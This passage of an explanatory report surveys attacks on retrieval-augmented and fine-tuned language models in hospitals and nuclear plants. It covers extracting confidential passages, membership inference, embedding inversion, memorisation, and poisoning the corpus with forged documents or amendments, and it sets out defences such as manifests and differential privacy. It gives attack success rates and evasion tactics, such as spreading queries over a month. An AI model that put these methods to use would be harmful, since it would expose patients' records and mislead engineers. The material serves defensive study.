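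*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared six such attacks on the same systems. In each attack, the attacker could ask 200 questions and see only the answers. Each attack's score was the number of different passages it recovered, as a percentage of the most that 200 questions could have returned. A score of 80% therefore doesn't mean that the attacker has 80% of the collection.

The best attack scored 88.3% on a collection of company emails when the assistant ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and 83.2% with GPT-5.1. On a medical collection, the same attack scored 50.1% and 43.8%. Against DeepSeek-V3 it scored only 6.8% on the emails, but another attack scored 64.4%. A hospital that tests its assistant against only one attack may therefore see a low score even though another attack could succeed much more often.

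Zhang and colleagues found that two separate factors explain most of the result:

share recovered ≈ share of new passages retrieved × share of questions that trigger a leak

For GPT-5.1 on the medical collection, the best attack retrieved 49.0% of the possible passages and triggered a leak 84.0% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives 41.2%, close to the measured 43.8%. Models that follow instructions better tended to leak more. So did systems that stuck more closely to their sources, a trait physicians want in an assistant.

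If the assistant checks permissions before it searches, these methods recover only text that the user could have opened anyway. But an employee, or someone using a stolen account, could still collect text from thousands of documents without opening any of them. A limit on questions and an alert for unusual patterns would help, though a patient attacker can spread 200 questions over a month. Only 16 of the 118 studies in Liu and colleagues' review considered an attacker with legitimate access.

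An attacker doesn't need the exact wording either. When Liu's team asked Phi-4, a Microsoft model, for a detailed paraphrase, the model copied a long passage in under 5% of cases but revealed 46% of the facts the researchers were looking for.

An attacker may only want to know whether a RAG system holds a particular document. In a membership inference attack, the attacker asks questions about the document and judges from the answers whether the system has it. If the corpus belongs to an HIV clinic, knowing that it contains a patient's letter reveals the diagnosis. In one test that Liu and colleagues report, such guesses were right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is not accurate enough to prove anything about one patient, but it could strengthen a suspicion.

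### What the index and the cache reveal

A program trained for the purpose can turn the embeddings in a search index back into approximate text, because an embedding has to preserve a passage's meaning to be useful. An institution may be tempted to guard embeddings less carefully than the documents because they look like meaningless numbers. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which the reconstructed text scored 83 out of 100 for overlap with the original. After the researchers encrypted the embeddings in a way that still allowed searching, the score fell to 12.

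In another test, a general-purpose reconstruction program recovered almost nothing from clinical notes. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the program's poor handling of medical language, so the result doesn't prove that a hospital's embeddings are safe. Some databases also only mark an embedding as deleted and keep it until somebody rebuilds the index, so a patient's letter may remain recoverable after the hospital has erased it. An attacker needs a copy of the index to recover text in these ways, so the risk comes mainly from intruders, administrators and outside hosting companies.

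A cache can also leak information through response times. Some servers keep the model's calculations from recent requests and reuse them when a new request begins with the same text, which makes the response faster. A user who measures these times may be able to tell that somebody has recently asked about a particular patient or fault, without seeing the question or the answer.

Some systems also store whole answers and reuse them for similar questions. In the invented plant, the contractor could then receive the answer written for the engineer, including the detail about the misaligned shaft, even though every search had respected permissions. Giving each user or clearance level a separate cache prevents both problems, though it slows the system somewhat. Arceo and Narsing exclude timing and cache leaks from their guarantee, so a system with a perfect score on their test could still leak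 in these ways.

Faults in shared software can also leak private data. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault in an open-source component of ChatGPT that exposed users' names, email addresses and payment details.

### Separate indexes and separate models

As well as labelling documents, an institution can build a separate index for each clearance level. One wrong label then can't expose the whole collection, though a document filed in the wrong index is still exposed. The system also has to choose the right index for each question. In *Context Kubernetes* (2026), a system that sent each question to a limited set of sources delivered no documents outside the user's role. It found useful material for 105 of 134 answerable questions, but nothing useful when it sent a question to the wrong source. A simple permission filter, limited to returning about as many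 documents, found useful material for 116.

Fine-tuned models need their own protection, because a permission check on the search engine doesn't cover what the model learned in training. One approach is to train a small add-on, called an adapter, for each clearance level and load only those the user is cleared for. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) reports much less leakage of personal data when the user lacked the right key, and performance close to an unprotected model's when the user had it. However, a user with the key can still extract whatever that adapter has memorised. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that training and maintaining adapters takes more work as the number of roles grows. A plant with three clearance levels could manage this more easily than a hospital where access depends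 on which patients a nurse is treating this week.

### Filtering the answer

An output filter compares the finished answer with the protected documents and removes matching text. Liu and colleagues tested one that blocked any run of eight matching words. An automated attacker could ask three questions about each document and adjust them based on the replies. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model.

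| Protection | Long passage copied | Hidden facts recovered | Source document identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 60.0% | 25.0% |
| Output filter | 0% | 48.3% | 42.5% |
| Output filter and an instruction to summarise | 0% | 39.2% | 40.0% |
| Output filter and permission check | 0% | 22.5% | 20.0% |

The filter stopped all the copying, but most of the restricted facts still appeared in the answers. It barely affected answers to ordinary questions, so it is worth having where the exact wording matters, as with a licensed manual. It does little to protect a diagnosis, which can be given in a word or two. The permission check blocked more of the facts, and some of those that still got through came from documents the user was allowed to read but not quote.

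These percentages come from only 40 documents, and some were Wikipedia articles that the model may already have known. With the filter on, the attacker recovered 63% of the facts from Wikipedia and 24% from scientific papers. The figure for scientific papers is probably closer to what a hospital would see. The number of questions mattered even more. After one question, the attacker had only 3.3% of the facts, so a single-question test would have made the filter look excellent.

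A filter can also work less well in some languages than in others. Liu and colleagues cite a screening model that blocked English-language attempts to extract text but let through 7.5% of attempts in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili. A hospital in Brussels would need to test its filter in French and Dutch.

Removing restricted content before it reaches the answering model avoids some of these weaknesses. *SD-RAG* (2026) uses a second model to cut such content from the retrieved passages, and reports a privacy score up to 58% better than that of earlier methods. This approach suits documents that are only partly restricted, such as a maintenance report with one paragraph about a security door. But the second model can make mistakes that a fixed rule would not.

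### Adding noise to retrieval

Differentially private retrieval adds random noise so that no single document can change the answers by more than a set amount. It protects against membership inference in particular. In one test that Liu and colleagues report, it cut the accuracy of membership guesses from 70.2% to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The system's accuracy on its own task fell by 2.6%.

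That is a good result, but stricter settings can make answers much worse. Another method, which added noise as the model wrote, produced incoherent text at the strongest levels of protection. An older, simpler method, which only drops passages that aren't close enough to the question, reduced copying but also cut a standard score for answer quality from 0.39 to 0.13.

The protection also weakens with each question, because each answer reveals a little more about the documents behind it. One system answered hundreds of questions within a fixed limit on disclosure by permanently withdrawing each document once it had contributed enough to the answers. This might suit a research archive, where no single record matters much, but it wouldn't work in a nuclear plant, where a frequently used pump procedure could disappear from the search while engineers still needed it.

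## Recovering confidential training documents from the model

The invented plant fine-tuned its base model on 20,000 incident reports. The weights may now store some sentences from those reports so exactly that a user could recover them by typing the words that came before. Researchers call this memorisation. Permission checks on the search engine don't prevent this leak, and deleting a report from the search index doesn't remove it from the weights.

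Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that they could extract hundreds of training passages word for word from a language model, and Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT in 2023. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), later work found that larger models reproduce more of their training text, and that models reproduce more of the text that appears repeatedly in their training data.

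### Why some passages stick

Training adjusts the model's weights to make each correct next token more probable. General knowledge of English and medicine is enough to predict much of a discharge letter, but not the patient's name. Training can make the name more probable only by storing something about that letter in the weights. If the same text appears in ten letters, each copy changes the weights in the same direction.

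The probability that a model writes a passage of n tokens after a given opening is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

P(passage | opening) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The chance that a model reproduces a 50-token passage exactly is about one in a quadrillion if it gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, 0.5% if each probability is 0.9, and 61% if each is 0.99. A moderate rise in the model's confidence can therefore make a passage that nobody could recover appear most of the time.

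However, a name's frequency in the training data does not reliably predict whether it will leak. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) compared how often each name occurred in a set of German hospital letters with how often a fine-tuned model produced it. Frequency explained less than 24% of the variation. Names in page headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the team made each training step about ten times larger. Szep and colleagues suspect that the surrounding text and the name's usefulness for the model's task matter more.

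### Testing what a model has kept

The usual test gives the model the opening of a training document, often 50 tokens, and checks whether the model continues with the original words. Exact matching misses text with small changes. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google found about 24 times as much memorised text in its models, on average, when it also counted these near-copies.

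A model can also reproduce training text by guessing it correctly, without having memorised it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested the OLMo 2 32B model on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles that appeared after its training data ended. It completed the next ten tokens correctly for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent leaks were predictable text. When it had to complete 50 tokens, it succeeded for 0.74% of the training passages and 0.04% of the new ones. A hospital can run the same comparison if it keeps some discharge letters out of the training set.

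Memorised text can still be very hard to extract. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of the novel *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker could reliably recover only 12.3% of it word for word within 100,000 attempts at each passage. The lower figure is the relevant one for an employee typing questions, but someone with a copy of the weights can calculate how likely the model is to produce any suspected passage, without having to generate it.

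An institution can also plant a harmless secret in its training data and check afterwards how strongly the model favours it. Suppose the plant adds an invented six-digit serial number to one report. After training, it ranks all one million possible numbers by the probability the model gives them. The usual score, called exposure, is

exposure = log₂(number of possibilities) − log₂(rank of the planted number)

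A number in the middle of the ranking scores 1, which is no sign of memorisation, while a number in first place scores 19.9. To use this test, the plant has to insert the number before training starts.

### What fine-tuned medical models gave back

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two eight-billion-parameter models to suggest diagnoses from a patient's history and laboratory results, using records of 10,000 patients at Yale New Haven Health. They then gave each model the opening of every training record and counted how often the model's continuation contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the original.

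| Length of opening, in tokens | Llama 3, before fine-tuning | Llama 3, after | Med-Llama-3, before | Med-Llama-3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 2.3% | 0% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 3.9% | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| 200 | 0.7% | 17.3% | 1.0% | 22.3% |
| 300 | 4.2% | 23.8% | 5.2% | 25.9% |
| 500 | 7.2% | 28.2% | 8.8% | 30.5% |

The top row is probably closest to what a curious colleague could achieve, since 50 tokens is only two or three sentences. Someone who can type 500 tokens of a patient's record already knows a good deal about that patient. The untuned models had never seen these records, so their results of 7% to 9% in the bottom row show how much of the text was predictable.

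Med-Llama-3 gave its best diagnoses after seven passes through the data. Memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass, while the model was still improving. Stopping training after the seventh pass therefore limits memorisation but doesn't prevent it. With 100-token openings, the share of records with a match rose from 7.5% after seven passes to 11.6% after ten.

Across 10,000 outputs, the fine-tuned Llama 3 reproduced 3,192 identifiers from the matching patient records: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Li and colleagues give no count for the untuned model. Szep's team found that untuned models could already produce some correct dates and postal codes, so some of the 2,212 dates or ages may be guesses. Some of the names may also belong to doctors rather than patients.

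Szep and colleagues got a much less worrying result. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich hospital, training each model for 10 to 25 passes depending on the data. Given the 50 tokens before each name, the model produced one correct name, the same number as before fine-tuning. When the researchers also supplied the name's first letter, fine-tuning raised the number of correct answers from 25 to 91, but these covered only 15 different names both before and after.

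Li's team counted any long run of matching text as a success, though much of it would not identify anyone, while Szep's team counted only a particular name in a particular place. Szep's model was also much smaller, and the names appeared only in its input letters, never in the answers it was trained to produce. Neither study shows the most a skilled attacker could recover, and Szep and colleagues describe their test as roughly a lower limit.

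Institutions that download a medical model also get any text it has memorised. Me-LLaMA's training data included anonymised intensive-care notes. Li's team found that it reproduced long stretches of text from 15.3% of the notes they tested, compared with 0.1% for a smaller, general baseline model. Further fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove memorised text. After fine-tuning on exam questions, Meditron, another medical model, still reproduced most of the clinical-guideline passages it had reproduced before.

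### One set of weights for every reader

The plant's search engine can leave security documents out of a contractor's results, but the model can't leave out the weights it learned from those documents, because every answer uses the same weights and nothing marks which ones came from which report. A contractor who types the start of a sentence from a restricted report may get the model to complete it, even if the search engine returned nothing.

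The information-flow rule for summaries applies to training as well. Only people allowed to read every training document may use the model:

readers(model) = readers(d₁) ∩ readers(d₂) ∩ … ∩ readers(dₙ)

If even one of the 20,000 incident reports is about physical security, this rule allows only the few dozen people cleared for that report to use the model. That is strict, given that a model memorises only a small part of its training data, but the plant can't tell in advance which part that will be.

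Sütfeld and Thore note that if the rules for training data also cover the trained model, Nordic operators will find it difficult to train one model on data from several plants. They add that where data must stay on site, fine-tuning may have to happen there too, which can require more powerful computers than answering questions does.

Training a model to refuse requests for its training documents hides memorised text but may not remove it. Models trained as chatbots rarely reproduce their training data in standard tests, but *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how researchers recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT by fine-tuning it. Someone who can fine-tune a hospital's model could try the same, so the model's refusal to reveal a patient's record is weak evidence that the record is no longer stored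 in it.

### Retrieval or fine-tuning

Retrieval is the safer choice when staff need facts from confidential documents. The hospital can restrict or delete a retrieved document at any time, and can have the assistant cite it whenever an answer depends on it. None of this works for a document the model was trained on, which the hospital could remove with certainty only by retraining the model without it. Retrieval can still leak documents when the permissions are wrong, but permissions are much easier to correct than a model.

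Fine-tuning is better suited to teaching a skill, such as writing in a fixed format or recognising a pattern across many cases. In Li's study, fine-tuning Llama 3 raised the share of patients whose first suggested diagnosis was correct from 48.6% to 54.8%. Gains were larger in some specialties, such as kidney medicine (12.6 percentage points). The researchers did not test whether retrieval could match these gains. Such a gain may justify fine-tuning in a hospital if only clinicians who are allowed to read the training records can use the model.

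The risk is also small when the training text is public. Atomic Canyon trained its FERMI search models on public regulatory documents, so anyone who extracted a passage would learn nothing secret. A plant could similarly use public reports to train a model on the industry's vocabulary, and keep its own reports in the search engine rather than in the training data.

### Removing duplicates and identifiers

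Removing repeated text takes little effort and is worth doing, but it may mostly remove harmless material. Li and colleagues sampled 400 passages that Meditron had memorised from clinical guidelines, and 192 were the same disclaimer. They recommend removing duplicates but did not measure how much it helps. Szep's finding about frequency suggests that a name occurring only once could still leak.

Removing identifiers does more to protect patients, because the model can't memorise a name that isn't in its training data. However, the software that finds identifiers misses some. Li's team checked 200 outputs by hand and found 30 identifiers that the software had missed, though 23 were only the patient's sex.

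The same outputs contained 98 other sensitive details outside the standard definition of an identifier, including histories of substance abuse and facts about relatives. Together, a rare illness, a date and a small town may identify a patient even if the name is missing. In *SoK*, a review of privacy in healthcare language models, Tahera, Sidhu and colleagues (2026) warn that an attacker can match such combinations with outside records. They add that identifiers may remain in logs and temporary files after software has removed them from the final dataset.

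Removing names is also often not enough to protect nuclear reports, because the substance itself is confidential. A report about a weakness in a security fence still describes that weakness after every name is removed.

#### Training the model to withhold names

Szep's team also trained fine-tuned models to prefer text with identifiers blanked out over text that included them. SecAlign uses the same kind of paired training against injected instructions. The largest model they tested this way, with eight billion parameters, produced 3 correct names when given the first-letter hint, down from 48. Its score on its ordinary task fell from 0.739 to 0.701.

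That is a large improvement with a modest downside, although it comes from a single training run and the method helped the smaller models less. The recovered newspaper articles are another reason for caution. A model trained to produce blanks more often may still contain the names, and further fine-tuning might make them recoverable.

### Training separately

The plant could give each clearance level its own model or, to save space, its own adapter on a shared base model. The contractor then couldn't recover a security report, because the contractor's model wasn't trained on any. This works only if the plant labels its reports correctly before training. It suits a plant with a few fixed clearance levels better than a hospital.

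#### Federated learning

In federated learning, several institutions train one model without collecting their records in one place. Each institution trains a copy on its own records and sends only the changes to the weights to a central server, which averages them and sends out the new model. The process then repeats. Sütfeld and Thore suggest this approach for Nordic plants that want a shared model, provided it comes with privacy guarantees.

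They are right to add that condition, because the changes themselves can reveal information about the training data. Tahera and colleagues describe attacks that use them to reconstruct clinical text or determine whether a particular patient's record was used in training. Small hospitals and patients with rare diseases are especially exposed.

Secure aggregation hides each hospital's changes from the server. Suppose two hospitals want to send the numbers 3 and 5. They agree on a random number, say 7. The first hospital adds it to its number and the second subtracts it. The server receives 10 and −2, from which it can work out only the total, 8.

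That protects the changes on their way to the server, but the finished model may still have memorised text from every participant. If five plants train a model together, an employee at one might recover a sentence from another's report. Federated learning keeps the original files on site, which may satisfy a data storage rule, but it does not limit what the shared weights contain.

### Differential privacy

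Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence the trained model. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the usual condition. For every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set of possible outcomes S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the training procedure, which includes some randomness. S could be all the models that complete a certain sentence with a certain patient's name. Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely that outcome may become when the patient's record is in the data, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. It should be far below one divided by the number of records, which is 0.00005 for the plant's 20,000 reports.

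With ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7. If a model trained without the record would reveal a certain diagnosis 1% of the time, a model trained with it can reveal it at most 2.7% of the time, plus δ.

The same limit applies to an attacker's suspicions. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a neighbour's record was in the training data. Ignoring δ, even unlimited study of the model can raise that estimate to at most 2.7% when ε = 1 and at most 80% when ε = 6.

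#### How the training works

Bhujel (2026), in *PrivMedChat*, describes the standard method as part of a system for training medical chatbots. For each record in a batch, software calculates the change to the weights that the record calls for, gᵢ. It shrinks any change longer than a fixed limit C, averages the results over the B records in the batch, and adds random noise:

change = (1/B) × Σ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + noise

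If C is 1 and an unusual record produces a change of length 5, the software divides that change by 5. This limits how much any one record can change the model, and the noise hides much of the remaining effect.

Every stage of training that uses the records adds to the total ε. Bhujel's system has three such stages, so if each had an ε of 2, the whole system would have an ε of 6. A hospital that asks a supplier about ε should check that the figure covers every stage.

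#### What it costs in accuracy

The loss of accuracy can be severe. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) trained models to assign diagnosis codes to discharge summaries, using 44,778 notes from an American intensive-care database. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of correct codes that the model found with the share of its assigned codes that were correct, and has a maximum of 1. The table shows the best private method at each ε, next to the limit on the attacker's suspicion.

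| ε | e^ε | A 1% suspicion can rise to | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | Not tested |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 0.26 |
| 4 | 55 | 36% | 0.29 |
| 6 | 403 | 80% | 0.33 |
| No privacy | No limit | 100% | 0.52 |

Even the weakest privacy setting lowered the score by more than a third. The best method at ε = 6 trained two larger models privately and used them to teach the small model. It took 38 to 49 hours, compared with three for ordinary training. Training only on artificial notes generated by a private model did worse, scoring about 0.22 at every setting.

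Dufour and Duncan also tried to work out which notes had been in the training data. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing, their attack scored 0.57 against the model without privacy protection and between 0.49 and 0.51 against the protected models, so it was weak even without the defence. A hospital might reasonably ask whether that protection is worth losing half the model's accuracy. But these scores are averages over thousands of notes, and a patient with a rare disease could be much easier to find than the average patient.

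The loss of performance varies greatly between tasks. In Szep's tests at ε = 6, the score for writing follow-up plans from discharge summaries fell only from 0.715 to 0.699, while the score for extracting facts from pathology reports fell from 0.862 to 0.551. The private model kept about 92% of the improvement from fine-tuning on the first task and about 46% on the second. The hospital had only 2,553 pathology reports, which probably explains part of the difference, since noise does more damage when there are fewer records to average it out.

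Privacy training did not remove every leak either. Over several training runs on the discharge summaries, it reduced the average number of names the model got right with the first-letter hint from 46 to 27. Some of those 27 may be common names that the model guessed, since the untuned model got 25 right.

### When many records contain the same fact

Differential privacy protects a single record, as the institution defines it. If a secret appears in k records, the model can still learn it from the other k − 1 when one is removed. Together, the k records can multiply an attacker's odds that the secret was in the training data by up to roughly e^(kε), compared with e^ε for one record, and δ grows too. With ε = 1, a 1% suspicion can rise to about 60% if the secret appears in five records, and to more than 99% if it appears in ten.

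*The Secret Sharer* (2018) tested differentially private training on a small language model, with a secret string planted once in the training data. The method eliminated memorisation of the string, and the best private model's prediction error was only 10% higher than an ordinary model's.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) introduces Google's model of that name as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy, with ε of at most 2. It performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Google's own test found no memorised training text, but the privacy guarantee covers only single sequences of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that the model can still supply a fact that appears in many sequences.

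Diwan, Wang and Alabi then tested VaultGemma on 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public text collection (*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*). VaultGemma completed 7.6% of the passages exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained on a similar recipe without the privacy method. Privacy training evidently helped, but much less than Google's result of zero suggests.

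The test included no comparison with text from outside the training data, so some of the 7.6% may be predictable text. VaultGemma's exact training data is also private. Still, the result is consistent with Google's guarantee, which does not cover repeated passages.

A hospital can reduce this problem by treating everything about one patient as a single record. Sinha and McKenna recommend this kind of grouping when it is clear which data belongs to whom. Grouping requires more noise for the same ε, and it doesn't cover a patient's details in a relative's file.

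A nuclear plant's records don't divide into obvious units to protect. A fault in a security door might appear in an incident report, a repair order, two contractors' invoices and a year of monthly summaries. To keep the fault confidential, somebody would have to find and group all of these documents before training, and anyone who can do that could also leave them out.

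## False documents in the retrieval corpus

Keeping confidential reports in the retrieval corpus instead of the training data makes leaks easier to control, but it also makes the assistant's answers only as reliable as the documents it searches. An attacker who wants an engineer to act on a wrong number can add a document containing that number to the corpus, which is one form of poisoning.

A false document can mislead an assistant without containing hidden instructions, because in RAG the model is meant to treat retrieved documents as evidence. Suppose a plant's approved procedure tells engineers to replace the feedwater pump's seal every 18 months, but a forged contractor report says 36 months. An assistant that answers "36 months" is working as intended, but from a false source. A filter that looks for hidden commands would find none in the report, and a design like CaMeL's would not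 block the answer either.

### Retrieved, then believed

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, a paper at the USENIX Security conference, set out two conditions for this attack. The search engine must return the false passage when somebody asks the question, and the model must then give the attacker's answer, usually with correct passages in the same context. The earlier formula for hidden instructions needs only small changes:

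P(wrong answer) = P(enters) × P(retrieved, once entered) × P(believed, once retrieved)

In one study, researchers picked questions and a wrong answer for each, such as Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI, then planted five false texts per question in databases of millions of texts. The system gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. On one standard question set, Natural Questions, the rate was 97%, although the attacker could not see the database or use the search model or the language model. The researchers assumed that the false texts had already entered the database, and noted that an insider could put them into a company's private one.

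That database held 2,681,468 genuine texts, which outnumbered the five planted for any one question by about 540,000 to one. The collection's size offered little protection because a search engine filters out texts on other subjects.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a common test called RSB for 13 attacks and seven defences. When they ran the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with the 97% above. They think the change of language model probably explains the difference.

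Planted instructions succeeded 94% of the time in the same RSB setup. With Anthropic's Claude, the most resistant of the ten models tested, that rate fell to 65%, but false documents still succeeded 56% of the time. Across all ten models, false documents succeeded between 54% and 76% of the time. Developers can train a model not to follow orders it finds in a document, but a well-written false document may contain no sign that it is false.

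These tests used general-knowledge questions, where a model might be able to detect a wrong answer. Models have not learned from public text how often a particular plant replaces the seal on a particular pump, so they have even less information for detecting a forged report about it.

### More correct passages, fewer successes

Zhang's team then expanded each collection in two stages with more texts containing the correct answers. The table shows how often two attacks succeeded. CorruptRAG is a later attack that has more effect per planted text.

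| Question set | Attack | Original collection | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Natural Questions | CorruptRAG | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| HotpotQA | PoisonedRAG | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | CorruptRAG | 99% | 47% | 12% |
| MS MARCO | PoisonedRAG | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| MS MARCO | CorruptRAG | 96% | 66% | 44% |

In the original Natural Questions collection, most searches returned only one correct text among the top five results, which left four places open to false ones. The added correct texts pushed many of the false ones out of the results and outnumbered those that remained. Adding correct text helps a great deal, but the stronger attack still worked on 44% of the MS MARCO questions.

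Findings on corpus size seem to conflict. In one reproduction of PoisonedRAG, the attack became less successful as the collection grew from tens of documents to over a thousand, but size made no difference in Chang's tests. The attack's success probably depends on how many genuine passages address the question. A plant with a million documents may have only one that gives the replacement interval for a certain seal.

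A poisoned corpus can also stop an assistant from answering. In RSB, three attacks of this kind made the system decline to answer 59% to 87% of the questions chosen from the Natural Questions dataset. After the large expansion, the attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time.

### The search engine, the model and a second database

*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tested 432 combinations of settings, using 100 pairs of similar questions from HotpotQA and MS MARCO, and estimated each setting's average effect on the attack success rate.

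The choice of language model mattered most. The rate was about 17 percentage points higher with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b than with Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which declined to answer more often. Compared with keyword search, embedding-based search lowered the rate by 7 points, and a search that followed links between related documents lowered it by 14. Retrieving five passages instead of two made a false passage 9 points more likely to appear among them. Passage length made hardly any difference.

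Adding a second, clean copy of the database lowered the attack's success rate by about 4 percentage points, but poisoning both copies raised it by about 6. A plant that checks its own files against a separate industry database might therefore gain some protection, but it would lose that protection if it copied unverified reports into both.

The result for keyword search is a concern for Hokkaido's assistant, which searches by keyword, but it may not apply to other attacks. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) tested false passages written in a different way, and their success rates were 0% to 1.1% against keyword search, compared with 3% to 10% against an ordinary embedding search. However, the keyword search found the right document for only 7% of questions, so it was not a usable alternative. An institution can't tell from these two studies which kind of search is safer for its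 own documents.

### Sixty rules and one false one

Specialised collections can be very small. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated military base where a language model directs six drones and ground robots. Before each decision, the model receives the three most relevant written rules from a collection of 60.

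The researchers planted one rule that sent every unit to the same gate, which would leave the others unguarded. The rule reached the model's context for 17 of 20 commands, although they had not written it for any particular command. When they planted five rules, false rules filled an average of 2.65 of the three places for retrieved text.

The 85% covers only the first condition, retrieval. Solanki and colleagues counted a mission as a failure whenever a planted rule reached the context, whatever the model then decided, so the figure isn't comparable with PoisonedRAG's 90%. The attacker also had permission to add rules and knew which embedding model the system used. Still, each search returns three of the 60 rules, and a false rule needs to beat very few genuine ones.

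### False building regulations

The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, November 2026) reports the published test closest to a plant's procedures. It uses the UK's Approved Documents, the official guidance on meeting building regulations, which give exact values for measurements such as the width of an escape stair. The collection had 850 passages, and the test had 150 questions.

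With five false passages per question, the attack succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions (22%), far below the rates in PoisonedRAG. The false text was retrieved even when the attacker planted only one passage. The assistant cited that passage in every answer, but the attacker's value replaced the correct one in only about 13% of answers. With five passages, that share rose to about 24%. The model usually also had the genuine regulation in its context, and often relied on it instead.

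The scoring was also strict, since an answer that gave both values did not count as a success. About 60% of the answers lacked the correct value when the attacker planted five passages. Getting no usable number is less dangerous for an engineer than getting a wrong one, but the attack has still made the assistant less useful.

Wrong answers didn't sound any less certain. Without an attack, 91% of the answers the model rated most certain were correct. With false passages in the collection, this fell to 62%, although the model still gave three quarters of its answers the top rating. Staff therefore can't use the assistant's tone or stated confidence to decide which answers to check.

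Forged amendments produced the most worrying result for a nuclear plant. In three of the thesis's test cases, a forged notice said that a 2026 amendment had changed a value. All 18 answers presented the false value as the current rule. The scoring marked ten as correct because they also gave the original value. One answer gave the genuine stair width of 800 mm as the 2019 rule, then said that the amendment had raised it to 900 mm.

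Three cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the weakness is plausible. Plants often revise procedures, so a document presented as a revision looks normal, and it is reasonable for a model to use the newer of two values. Even without an attack, when the collection included genuine amendments, the same assistant presented a rule that was not yet in force as current in its answer to one of five questions about dates.

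### Few authors, but few second opinions

Anyone can edit Wikipedia or put up a web page, but a plant's procedures usually have few authors, a revision number and a formal approval, so an outsider can't simply add one. When somebody disputes a value, the plant can look up who approved it and when, which is rarely possible with a web page.

These controls cover only part of what an assistant reads. The invented plant approves its procedures but takes in contractors' reports every night. A hospital committee may approve treatment guidelines, but thousands of notes and outside letters enter patient records without such review. If the search engine treats all these documents alike, it can rank a contractor's report as high as an approved procedure, or higher.

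A controlled collection also contains fewer documents that could contradict a false one. RSB's expansions worked because they added many texts with the correct answer, while a well-run document system tries to keep one current version of each procedure. That is good practice for people, but it leaves only one genuine passage to contradict a false report. Staff also tend to trust an answer more when it cites the plant's own files than when it cites a website.

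The strict approval process is therefore worth a lot, but only if the assistant can tell approved documents from the rest.

### Approving documents before the assistant reads them

The simplest way to exclude unapproved or altered documents is with a manifest, a list of approved documents with a hash for each. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a different hash. The assistant can then ignore any document whose hash isn't on the list. If the approver also signs the list digitally, an intruder can't add a file to it without the approver's secret key.

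The building-regulations thesis also tested an unsigned manifest against a second attack, this one on the network of facts that its software, LightRAG, builds from the documents. The manifest cut the attack's success rate from 15.7% to 2.3%. Correct answers to the attacked questions rose from 42% to 86%, and the assistant refused none of them. Accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall, but the test was unlikely to show a loss because every genuine document was on the manifest.

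The remaining 2.3% comes from applying the manifest during a search, after LightRAG has already indexed the documents. When LightRAG indexes a document, it writes short descriptions of people, objects and rules, and keeps no record of where those descriptions came from. The manifest blocked the false documents' own passages, but some of their content still reached the model through these descriptions. A hospital that has software summarise its records in advance could have the same problem. He concludes that an institution should check documents before indexing them.

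A manifest lists approved documents but doesn't ensure that they are true. In the thesis, attackers who knew about the defence gained nothing, but none of them could get a document approved. An attacker who had approval rights, or who persuaded a busy approver to sign a false revision, would defeat the manifest completely. Late approval can also do harm, because the assistant can't use a genuine safety notice until somebody adds it to the list.

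A signature on a contractor's report can at least prove which company sent it. The plant could let the assistant use these reports as evidence of what the contractor found, but take limits and intervals only from approved procedures. Software should enforce this rule before the search. In one study cited in the thesis, labelling each text with the credibility of its source only reduced an attack's success rate from 89.2% to 45.7%, because the model still received the doubtful texts and they could influence its answers.

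### Filtering out text that ranks too well

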